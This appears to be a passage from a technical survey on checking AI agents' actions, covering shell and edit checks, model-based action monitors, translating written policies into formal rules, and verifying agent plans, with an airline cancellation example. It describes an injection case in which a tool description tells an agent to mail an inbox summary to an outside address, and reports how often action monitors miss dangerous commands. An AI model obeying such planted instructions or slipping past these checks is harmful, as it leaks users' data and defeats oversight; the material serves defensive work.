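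Lightweight checks can also catch errors that give no reason to run heavier ones. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested deterministic checks that run before an agent's shell command or code edit takes effect. It fixed the correct effect of each action in advance and sorted the outcomes into three classes. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the action is refused or does nothing, so the agent can retry. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect but raises no error, so nothing prompts the agent to recover.

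The shell benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth are valid, and the rest have a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an invalid long or short option. The verifier uses the shell to parse the command, looks for the program, and compares the options with those in the tool's help text. Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, with a median time of 2.55 milliseconds. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors and rejected no valid command. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because the software had failed to extract a real option from the help text.

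Althoubi therefore proposes that the exact checks block commands and the option check only warn. He cut warnings on valid commands to 7.0%, without missing any more errors, by also ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option. Having the option check only warn matters more in real use than on the benchmark, where four fifths of the commands are invalid. If only 4% were invalid, as in the airline example, nearly two thirds of all alarms would be false even at the 7.0% rate.

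For code edits, safety depended mostly on how the agent specified the location. Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 Python files after small changes such as a shifted line. Edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never failed silently, because a stale quotation didn't match. A stricter program that refuses ambiguous matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the disturbed single-location edits, against 98% for loose matching. For the airline, a call to cancel "the second booking on the profile" would be like an edit addressed by line number. If the call included a reservation number and a user ID, software could compare them.

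These checks show whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is the right action, so a well-formed call to cancel the wrong booking would pass. The test errors were synthetic, and the 42 real model-written commands in the study were all valid, so the study did not measure how many real mistakes the checks would catch.

A quick early check can approve actions as well as reject them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes this approach in the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything run at once, and so do edits inside the project, which version control can reverse. A model judges every other action. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons more slowly only if that answer is to block. This second stage cut the share of real actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed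 rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of only 52.

Whether the slow stage helps depends on how common violations are. With the airline's costs and 4% of requests in violation, it would raise monthly losses from about $9,400 to $13,800. If only one request in a thousand were a violation, it would cut losses from about $4,400 to $540.

More checking does not always improve results. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent had a 76.6% success rate when a model checked only the 4% of steps where the agent was finishing its work. The rate was 75.0% when the model checked every fifth step, which covered 21% of steps. *Sherlock* (2025) found that more expensive verifiers were sometimes no more accurate, and that redundant checks could reduce accuracy by producing conflicting verdicts.

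### Should proof be the default?

*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues for a mandatory symbolic gatekeeper when three conditions hold: there are hard constraints that someone can specify, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. The paper calls a system certified only if every output that reaches the user has passed a symbolic check. Its design is a propose-and-check loop like LLM-Modulo, with a conventional solver that takes over if repeated attempts fail.

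The main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer starting digits. AKOrN, a stronger network, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles. Checking a finished grid takes less than a microsecond, so a system can use the network's answer when it is valid and call a symbolic solver when it isn't.

Kong and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that larger models will learn to obey the constraints unaided. They cite GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but that result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. They also cite a theorem that a neural network must err on some inputs, but it doesn't establish how often. Their better reply is that, as with planners, a high success rate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

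Another objection is that a model can call a solver when it needs one. Advocates of formal checks reply that the model may skip the call, mistranslate the problem or ignore the result, so software should force the call and treat the verdict as final. That prevents skipped calls and ignored results, but not mistranslation. Some also object that real constraints are messy, and the advocates answer that a system can still enforce the known part. The last objection is that models can translate rules into formal language or do the verifying themselves. The advocates accept a model that translates rules for a sound checker, but not one that replaces the checker, because a learned judge will sometimes accept a violation.

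The first row of the worked example supports their position, since all three conditions hold and the rule is clearly better than the judge. The conditions also hold in the third row, with 1,000 requests and monthly policy changes, but there the judge is better. The conditions account for the effort of running a check but not of writing it, which hardly matters for Sudoku because its rules never change. The gatekeeper also certifies only compliance with the encoded rule, so it would still certify the two bad refunds a month.

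*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that a tool call run only if the agent supplies a proof that the call keeps the agreed constraints in every outcome the tool's model allows. Software checks the proof. In the paper's travel example, the agent must prove that each booking keeps total spending within €2,000. The customer doesn't have to set a limit for each payment, and the agent can make the bookings in any order. Where a clause needs judgment, such as the quality of a hotel, the parties agree in advance on an AI model and prompt. The proof then treats that model's recorded rating as true.

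For the airline's cancellation rule, such a proof would establish little that a rule engine could not. Requiring one could also block valid requests, because the agent might not find a proof in time. If that happened to more than 9% of valid requests, the formal rule would lose its entire advantage over the judge. The approach makes more sense for a long task with many possible routes, or for two companies that cannot inspect each other's agents. Ciliberto and colleagues say its usefulness depends on how much work it takes to write contracts and find proofs, which they have not yet measured.

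Anthropic takes the opposite approach with Claude Code, using a fallible model to judge actions because it can cover those for which nobody has written a rule. The company describes sandboxing the agent as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs its own configuration. Users who are asked about every action may approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid participants in which people stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the model stopped 89%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

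Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a different argument against relying on proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a proof of safety shifts the problem to getting the model of the world and the specification right, and that he would rather people spent the time working out the threats directly. He mainly criticizes proofs about neural networks and biology. His objection is weaker against a rule that compares a booking time with a clock, which needs very little model of the world.

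The worked example supports broad coverage. If the formal rule covers only 80% of violations and nothing checks the rest, the airline misses about 82 violations and loses roughly $16,600 a month, more than three times as much as with the judge alone. The rule would need to cover about 95% of violations to match the judge. If the airline keeps the rule for that 80% and has the judge check for the rest, monthly losses fall to about $2,300, even though valid requests must now pass both checks.

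## Turning written rules into formal ones

The formal rule in the worked example missed 0.5% of violations because of encoding defects, which are errors in translating the English policy into a formula. Language models now do much of this translation, a practice researchers call autoformalization. A checker can't detect a bad translation. For instance, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that its monitor enforces a policy correctly, but only on the assumption that the policy faithfully states what the user wants.

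### A procedure

No single test establishes that a translation is right, so it makes sense to combine several cheap ones:

1. Number the clauses of the written policy, splitting sentences until each clause makes one demand.
2. Fix the vocabulary. For each predicate, write down its name, its data source, its units, and its value when the data are missing.
3. Draft the formal rule from that vocabulary only, and label each part with the number of its clause.
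4. Test the draft on cases that somebody has marked as allowed or forbidden by reading the English, before seeing the formula.
5. Have a model or a person who has not seen the policy translate the formula back into English.
6. Compare the two English texts clause by clause, in both directions.
7. Have the person responsible for the policy approve the result, partly by deciding concrete cases.

The cancellation policy has six clauses: the handover of flown trips, the four grounds for cancelling, and the customer's explicit yes.

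A fixed vocabulary matters most when several people or several model calls draft rules separately. If one rule uses `business` and another uses `cabin_is_business`, a solver treats the two as unrelated and misses any conflict between the rules. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, avoided this by putting the same list of 85 variables and their types in every prompt when they translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

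The test cases work best in pairs that differ in one fact. A pair for the 24-hour clause could be two uninsured, unflown economy bookings on a flight that the airline has not cancelled, one made 23 hours and 59 minutes ago and the other 24 hours and 1 minute ago. If both were business-class bookings, the rule would allow both cancellations, so the pair would not test the clause.

### The hotel that starts three days late

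A published example shows how easily a bad translation can pass a test. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, a system for checking what agents have done, describe a user who wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The total is $750, which is within the budget. The example encodes the date requirement as

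```
has_flight implies checkin >= arrival
```

This formula correctly rejects the booking, but it says "on or after arrival day". The user's sentence calls for `checkin = arrival`. Three test cases separate the two:

| Check-in, for arrival on 16 March | The user's sentence | `checkin >= arrival` | `checkin = arrival` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Forbids it | Rejects | Rejects |
| 16 March | Allows it | Accepts | Accepts |
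| 19 March | Forbids it | Accepts | Rejects |

Only the last case exposes the mistake, but the published example includes only the first. Someone who thinks of the requirement as a guard against booking the hotel too early would probably write only the first two tests and miss the mistake, which leaves the traveller without a room for three nights. A requirement that two values be equal needs tests below, at and above the right value.

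A traveller whose flight lands at one in the morning may well want the room from the night before, but the sentence as written forbids that. Both formulas reject the booking, and so would a perfect translation. Only the user can say that the sentence was wrong, which is one reason for the approval step.

### Coverage and faithfulness

Numbered clauses let a reviewer check separately for coverage (every clause has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule has a clause). The formal policy lacks coverage if it omits the requirement for the customer's explicit yes. If it refuses all cancellations at weekends, it lacks faithfulness, because no clause contains that restriction.

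The hotel rule passes both tests if they only match rules to clauses, since there is one rule and one clause. A stricter standard compares what the rule and the clause mean. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, calls this standard mutual entailment: the written policy and the formal one must allow and refuse the same actions in every state the system can reach. The hotel rule meets half of this standard, because every booking that satisfies the sentence also satisfies the formula, but some bookings satisfy the formula and not the sentence.

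Nobody can check mutual entailment directly, because ordinary language has no exact meaning for software to compare with the formula. Any model or person who makes the comparison is using judgment. The position paper therefore divides the problem into three open questions: how to specify what words such as "sensitive" refer to, how to restrict the text and the formula so that they can be compared reliably, and how to bound the remaining difference between them.

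For a small rule, a person can come close to verifying the translation by checking every case. The six predicates in the cancellation rule have 64 combinations, of which the formula allows 29 and refuses 35. A policy officer could decide all 64 from the English in an afternoon and compare the results with the formula. That would settle the logic but not the meaning of the predicates, such as whether `flown` is true of a customer who checked in and then missed the plane.

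High coverage is little evidence that a translation is faithful. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate the medical policy that Hong and colleagues used into Cedar, a language for access rules. The policy has 88 rules, and Hong and colleagues had written guardrails for 23 of them by hand. In the automated version, a hard critic checks syntax, data types, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a model compares the meaning of the translation with the original text. The automated version covers more of the policy than the handwritten guardrails.

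Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. The block rate alone doesn't show whether the rules correctly enforce a demanding policy or translate it too strictly. Because the runs were recordings, the agent also couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job.

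Hong and colleagues did label every rule with its source. This makes one kind of unfaithfulness easy to find, because the labels show which rules came from their software and have no basis in the policy text. One of these rules, on the priority of service requests, fired 280 times. A hospital reviewing the policy could decide whether to keep those rules.

### How often models mistranslate

The most frequently cited figures come from planning. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. So roughly three in four of the solvable translations would have led to a valid plan for a different task. Dantas and colleagues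 report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct on one benchmark. Both figures are from the GPT-4o era and shouldn't be used to estimate error rates for current models.

The test behind the 24.8% figure first adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met. It then checks whether the objects in the two problems can be matched so that all facts correspond. A translation that names the blocks differently or leaves out an obvious fact still counts as correct.

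Even with newer models, a translation that works is not always right. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the planning domain, led to a plan that the validator VAL approved, and satisfied a model acting as critic. A translation that failed went back to the translating model with specific feedback, up to twice. Translations often passed these checks, but their agreement with the reference problem varied more, especially for problems with durations and quantities. Most experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because for many of the domains Rosa and colleagues could compare only the listed facts and goals, which can count a correct problem as wrong if it is written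 differently.

Single rules are easier to translate. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool called Monty and tested it on 541 statements about Java methods, such as what a list should contain after an insertion. On a subset of 96 statements, GPT-5.5's first translation was right for 85 and Claude Opus 4.8's for 87. Models had written most of the English statements from the formal ones, so the English was probably tidier than that of a company's policy manual.

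Unusual rules may be the most likely to be mistranslated. When the English statements were deliberately false about the code, the open model GPT-oss translated only 36 of 66 (55%) correctly on its first attempt, compared with 85% on the main set. Liu and colleagues suggest that models favour statements that look valid. An airline's rules do describe its actual policy, but many are arbitrary, and a model could similarly replace an unusual rule with a more common one. Reviewers should first check the clauses that would surprise somebody from another airline.

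### Translating back without the original

A person or model that has just read "hotel must start on arrival day" may see what they expect in the formula. Blind back-translation avoids this by having a model translate the formula into English without seeing the requirement. For the hotel formula, the model should write something like "if there is a flight, check-in is on or after the arrival date". Anyone comparing that sentence with the requirement can notice the words "or after".

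In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement. The statements were written in Dafny, a language for programs with checkable contracts, or in one of three proof assistants, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. One model described the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement. A second model, which didn't see the formal statement, decided whether the description and the requirement meant the same thing. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract kept everything except the last element. The contract passed Dafny's verifier, as did all 182 defective contracts in the Dafny set, but the description mentioned the last element and the second model caught the mismatch.

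Benchmarks like this usually make defective examples by editing correct ones, so a judge can score well just by noticing edits. To prevent that, the group also edited correct statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a double negation. Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 contain statements edited this way.

Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of defective pairs caught. In the middle column, the single judge gets the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as claimcheck's judge.

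| Language | One judge sees both texts | Same, with advice | Blind back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The blindness matters. When the first model also saw the requirement, the share of defects caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Most of the gain over the advised judge came from fewer false alarms, and on Lean the share of defects caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. An airline willing to reread some good rules to avoid deploying a bad one could run both methods and review every rule that either one flags. The extra reading should be modest. At its false-alarm rate on Dafny, back-translation would wrongly flag three or four of the airline's 42 enforceable requirements if all the translations were right.

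The method may help stronger judges less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 when it saw both texts. With advice, it scored within a point of the two-step method on every language, although Amster and colleagues report this comparison only for a version in which the judge also sees the formula. They mention an earlier study, Mathesis, in which back-translation did worse than a direct judge. Each of their test items is a single contract or theorem, so the results don't show how well the method works on a long policy whose clauses refer to each other.

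Monty also translates the formula back, but it compares the two texts clause by clause. A model checks that the description contains every clause of the original and adds nothing, which tests coverage and faithfulness within one rule. Monty averages the scores from eight such checks and discards the translation if the average is below a threshold. This reduced wrong translations from 11 of 96 to 4 of 91 with GPT-5.5, and from 9 of 96 to 7 of 95 with Claude Opus 4.8. Monty returned no translation for the remaining statements, so somebody would have to write those by hand.

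A related but much weaker check starts from the formula. Hall and Eiers translated their 64 dialysis formulas into English and back, and a solver found that all 64 resulting formulas were equivalent to the originals. This is good evidence that the English descriptions are accurate, but poor evidence that the original translation was right, because a wrong formula can also come back unchanged. For example, the hotel formula `checkin >= arrival` would become "on or after the arrival date" and then `checkin >= arrival` again.

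### Several translations of the same rule

Asking a model to translate the same clause several times can reveal ambiguity. Hall and Eiers generated five translations of each requirement and used a solver to compare every pair. The solver searches for a situation that satisfies one formula but not the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns the situation it found.

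For a requirement about fluid temperature between 33°C and 40°C, some translations included the end points and others didn't, and the solver returned exactly 33°C and 40°C as the values where they disagreed. The same would probably happen with "within the last 24 hours", which leaves unclear whether a booking exactly 24 hours old counts. Of the 64 requirements, 12 produced more than one meaning. A model then reworded those 12, and the new translations of each agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but the rewording may have picked the wrong end point, so the user still has to review it.

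These disagreements are also the best cases to put to the person who approves the rule. Most policy officers can't read a formula, but they can say whether a customer may cancel at exactly 24 hours. When two plausible translations remain, Monty ends with a question of this kind, such as whether a statement about inserting an element should hold for an empty value. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with a program that knew the right answer, but real users would sometimes be unsure or wrong.

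Agreement between translations proves less than disagreement does. If a model translates "on arrival day" as "not before arrival" every time, all five formulas will match despite the error. Choosing the most common translation has the same weakness and also ignores how the formula will be used. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, Amazon Web Services, 2026) distinguishes two uses. A formula that a gate enforces must be sufficient, which means that everything it accepts also satisfies the written rule. A formula that somebody else relies on, such as a travel agency planning around the airline's policy, must be necessary, which means that everything that satisfies the written rule also satisfies the formula.

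Their method collects candidate formulas and has a solver arrange them from strict to permissive in what they call an entailment graph. To find a sufficient formula, the search starts from a strict candidate that satisfies the written rule. Before each move to a more permissive candidate, a model checks whether the additional cases it would allow still satisfy the text. For the hotel, the strict candidate is `checkin = arrival` and the permissive one is `checkin >= arrival`. The additional cases are those in which the traveller flies and the hotel starts after the arrival day. These plainly don't satisfy the text, so the search stays with the strict formula.

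In a study of 20 security rules for cloud services, where experts decided what each rule meant, this search never chose an unsafe formula. Taking the most common meaning gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases, and asking a model to pick the most consistent candidate did so in 10%. When the same model judged each whole formula without the graph, it chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. On 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed 3 unsafe choices from the graph, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

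The method deliberately errs towards strictness. If the model wrongly rejects a move, the search returns a formula that is stricter than necessary, and the airline turns away some customers whom its policy would have let cancel. Only a wrong acceptance lets a violation through. This makes sense for cloud security, but in the worked example wrong blocks were also a real problem, so an airline should also test the formula on cases the policy allows.

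### Rules that never apply and rules that conflict

A solver can find some defects without referring to the English. Hall and Eiers ask four questions about a set of rules of the form "if *p*, then *q*", given background facts (for example, that a flow rate is never negative). For each question, the solver looks for an example, and if it finds none, the rules may have a defect.

| Question | What the solver looks for | If it finds none |
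|---|---|---|
| Can all the rules hold together? | A state that satisfies every rule | The rules contradict each other |
| Can this rule ever apply? | A state in which *p* is true | The rule is vacuous |
| Can anything break this rule? | A state in which *p* is true and *q* false | The background facts already guarantee it |
| Does this rule add anything? | A state that breaks this rule but satisfies all the others | The rule is redundant |

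Vacuous rules are dangerous because they never cause an error message. For example, the airline's policy document has no status for a landed flight. Suppose a model writes a rule that forbids cancelling when a flight's status is "landed". If the background facts allow only the statuses in the document, the solver will find no state in which the rule applies. In use, the rule would not stop any customer who had already flown from cancelling. But the database may record landed flights under that name, in which case the rule is fine and the background facts need correcting, so somebody has to check which is true.

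Contradictions can hide from the first question. The cancellation policy sends flown trips to a human and says that "otherwise" the agent may cancel on certain grounds. A translation that drops the "otherwise" might contain

```
if flown then not may_cancel
if business then may_cancel
```

An unflown economy booking satisfies both rules, so the solver reports that they can hold together. The rules conflict only for a business-class customer who has flown part of the trip. It is therefore worth also checking, for each pair of rules, whether both conditions can be true at once and, if so, whether any outcome then satisfies both rules.

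By these tests, none of the dialysis requirements were contradictory or vacuous, but two were redundant. One of these covered venous pressure falling below its lower limit. Another requirement said the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The formal model treats every requirement as true, so in the model the pressure never falls below the limit and the first rule has no effect. In a hospital the pressure can fall that low, which is why the first rule exists. Deleting the rule automatically would be a mistake, and Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the rule.

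None of the four questions would catch the hotel rule. It can apply, somebody can break it, and it conflicts with nothing.

### Letting the translator answer "unsupported"

Some clauses have no good formal translation, and a model that must always produce one will tend to invent a substitute. For example, the airline policy requires the agent to state only what came from the customer or the tools. A translator might turn this into a check that every number in the reply also appears in a tool result. That check could be useful, but it would let the agent promise a free upgrade, because the promise contains no number, and the coverage list would still show the clause as done.

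*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written instructions of add-on tools for agents. The model that translates these instructions into formal rules may use only the actions, argument names and values that the software has observed in the run, and it must answer "Unsupported" when it can't express a rule in those terms. Ordinary software then checks each draft against the same vocabulary and reports any clause that doesn't fit.

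Under this restriction, the model can't invent predicates, but it can still misuse the ones it has. One instruction limited *bulk* changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so the system flagged a harmless change to a single event. In a test on 80 harmless runs, the system raised 8 false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of error to translations that are too broad or get the order of events wrong. Testing the translation on a change to one event and a change to fifty would have exposed the missing word.

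An "unsupported" answer is more useful if it names the term the translator couldn't express, because the remedy depends on the term. If the translator can't express `flown` because the tools return no status for a landed flight, the airline can add a field and keep the formal check. If the translator can't express whether an explanation is clear, no new field will help, so the clause goes to a judge.

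## Verifying a plan before it runs

Once the airline has formal rules, it can apply them to an agent's whole plan before the first tool call. If the plan breaks a rule, the agent can rewrite it, and nobody has to restore a cancelled booking. But a checker can't verify a plan such as "I'll look up the booking, make sure it qualifies and cancel it", because it doesn't specify which conditions the agent will test or what the agent will do if one fails.

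A language model could translate a plan written in English into a formal one. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-5 on PlanBench, a set of planning problems in English. For each plan, GPT-5 wrote a formal model of the states the plan passes through and a temporal logic formula stating that the plan eventually reaches its goal. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the formula held. NuSMV returned no result for 6.9% of the plans because of translation errors. On the rest it was right 95.9% of the time, or about 89% if the missing results count as wrong. When GPT-5 was asked directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long.

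Some generated models also passed NuSMV without fully reflecting the plan's meaning, and Ramani and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. GPT-5 wrote both the model and the goal, so one misreading could affect both.

It is safer to have the agent write its plan in a formal notation from the start, and to execute the same plan that the software checked. The notation determines what the software can check. The guarded transition system in the last row of the table is a graph of steps in which each branch has a condition on the data collected so far.

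| Form of plan | What a checker can decide | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear list of steps | Whether the steps come in an allowed order | What to do if the booking turns out to be too old |
| Workflow graph | Whether any path skips a required step or leads nowhere | What the steps return and when each branch applies |
| Planning language such as PDDL | Whether each action is possible after the previous ones, and whether the plan reaches its goal | In a classical plan, anything the agent learns only along the way |
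| Program | Whether values have the right types, and where data can flow, for every input | Whether this is the right program for the request |
| Guarded transition system | Preconditions, dead ends, and rules about order and data, on every branch | Situations that the planner did not foresee |

### Lists and graphs

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks linear plans for everyday tasks such as cooking for a dinner party. GPT-4 drafts a plan and translates the user's requirements into temporal logic rules, which are shown in English for the user to confirm or correct. A slider sets how strictly each rule applies. The model checker PRISM then tests the plan and sends any broken rules back to GPT-4, which gets three attempts in all.

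Twelve people tried the system with and without its main parts. They rated the full version higher for performance and satisfaction than a version without the rule translator. Without the translator, five people gave up after at most two attempts because they could see that the rules were wrong but couldn't fix them. The study did not measure how many plans were valid.

Users also need to review VeriPlan's rules carefully. One published example is meant to make playtime follow the school pickup, but its formula requires only that both events happen, so a plan with playtime first could pass. The sliders add another risk, because PRISM tests only a sample of the rules and is less likely to include the softer ones. This flexibility is more suitable for planning a dinner party than for issuing a refund. One participant, who was planning how to escort hospital patients, set the rule against leaving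 them unescorted to 70%.

Many agent frameworks already store workflows as graphs, which can have branches, unlike a linear list. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four frameworks and checks them for structural faults. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A test run with only urgent emails would not reveal the fault. The graph check finds it at once and returns the path that leads to the dead end.

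Agentproof tests whether every path to a sensitive tool includes human approval by removing the human steps from the graph. If the tool is still reachable, some path avoids approval. The same test would find a cancellation plan that skips checking whether the customer has flown. But the graph holds only the steps, not their results, so a plan that makes the check and then cancels regardless would pass.

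The software also has to recognise which steps a human performs. For the LangGraph framework, it looks for "human" in a step's name, so it would mistake an approval step called `supervisor_review` for a model call and raise a false alarm. It can also raise false alarms about paths that the branch conditions rule out, because it treats every path as possible.

Agentproof's rules about later steps are weaker than they look. A rule that a refund must follow a cancellation fails only if a second cancellation happens before the refund, so a plan that cancels one booking and ends without a refund would pass. The sample rule for software releases requires approval after the release, though most companies would want it before. Xavier and colleagues tested the system on 18 workflows they had written to include typical faults. It found structural faults in 5 of them, and 10 had no human approval step.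 These figures are evidence that the checks can find known faults, but they don't show how common such faults are.

In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model annotates each step with preconditions and postconditions, which state what the step needs and what it produces. The proof assistant Lean then checks that earlier steps supply everything a later one requires. In one coding workflow, the final step had to verify a fix using evidence from an earlier step. Before the workflow ran, Lean detected that this evidence would be unavailable because each step began with a fresh conversation.

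The proof assumes that a model achieves a step's postcondition whenever the precondition holds. In the sick-child example, Lean could therefore confirm that the step judging the reason receives the customer's message, but the proof would assume that the judgment is correct. After a run, separate checks, some using a model as judge, can look through the trace for steps where the assumption failed.

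Averaged over five models, workflows that passed solved 58.3% of a set of hard coding tasks, against 43.5% for workflows that failed. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Wang and colleagues compared only three passing and three failing workflows on each benchmark, so part of the gap may come from other differences between those workflows. The annotations were fairly reliable, since reviewers found mistakes in 36 of 1,460 and correcting them changed no verdict.

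### Plans as programs

A program can express branches and record where each value comes from. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer (2025) proposes that an agent write a complete program of tool calls, which a checker must approve before any of it runs. Because the agent finishes the program before any tool returns data, an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to it.

A malicious instruction can still get in earlier, for example through a tool's description. Suppose the description of a mail-fetching tool contains an instruction to send a summary of the inbox to an outside address, and the model writes a program that does so. Company rules forbid data from that tool in the body of an email to an outside address. A static analyser, which examines a program without running it, can trace the data from the call that fetches the mail to the call that sends the email, and reject the program.

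In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent writes a program that deletes `*.txt`. If the formal goal is only that the two files are gone, this program is correct. Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, to the deletion tool's contract. It guarantees that files not matching the pattern remain. But deleting every text file still meets the goal, so the goal needs its own frame condition stating that all files except those two remain. Likewise, the goal of cancelling one booking should include leaving the customer's other bookings alone.

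Meijer describes a design and reports no experiments, but others have built similar systems. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou (2026) uses a model checker to test an agent's program against temporal rules. When the program breaks a rule, the checker returns a counterexample that the agent can use to repair the program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a type system to rule out forbidden data flows for every input.

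### How Soteria checks a plan

Dantas and colleagues consider enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, one of the field's main open problems. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by writing each plan as a guarded transition system. It verifies the plan before execution, then uses it to guide the agent.

Soteria uses two kinds of formal rules. A tool contract specifies what must be true before a call and what the software may assume after it. A policy rule is a formula about the whole trace. For example, every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call confirming that the customer has flown no part of that reservation. Policy rules can also restrict where a value comes from, such as by requiring that the refund amount come from a reservation lookup so that the model can't invent one.

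A model drafted the contracts and policy rules, and the researchers reviewed them clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The final sets contain 24 policy rules for the airline, 33 for a retail company and 41 for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software.

The verifier works through the plan's states and keeps a symbolic state for each one, which is a formula that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. When the plan moves from one state to the next, the verifier adds the branch's condition, called a guard, and the postcondition of any tool the plan calls to the formula. Where branches meet, it joins their formulas with "or". It also logs the calls, with their order, arguments and results, and records which tool results each variable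 depends on.

The verifier, which uses Dafny, then makes three checks:

- **Preconditions.** At each tool call, the symbolic state and the guard must together imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Every intermediate state must be reachable with some values, and for all possible values there at least one guard must be true.
- **Policy compliance.** At every end point, the logged calls must satisfy every policy rule.

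A plan can also leave a step to a model, such as choosing among several flights. The plan then states a condition that the answer must meet, for instance that the flight has enough free seats for the family. The verifier assumes the answer meets this condition, and the software tests it when the answer arrives.

### The cancellation plan, step by step

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and only two rules apply. The customer must not have flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. He and colleagues use a faulty plan for this request, shown here in simplified notation:

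```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)        -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.created_at) -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              else                               -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(rid, reason)    -> DONE
```

The plan can end at `DONE` or at `NOT_PERMITTED`. The verifier builds up the following information along the way.

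| State | Added to the symbolic state on arrival | Calls in the log |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `rid` is a valid reservation number | None |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `resv` is the record for `rid` | Lookup |
| `CHECK_RULES` | `hrs` is the age of the booking | Lookup, age |
| `DO_CANCEL` | `hrs` is at most 24 | Lookup, age |
| `DONE` | The reservation is cancelled | Lookup, age, cancel |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` | `hrs` is more than 24 | Lookup, age |

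Suppose the cancel tool's precondition is a valid reservation number. The plan starts with one and never changes it, so the call passes the first check. The plan also passes the progress check, because it has one branch for bookings at most 24 hours old and another for older ones. Together they cover every booking, and both branches are possible. If the model had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, neither branch would have covered a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the plan would have failed this check.

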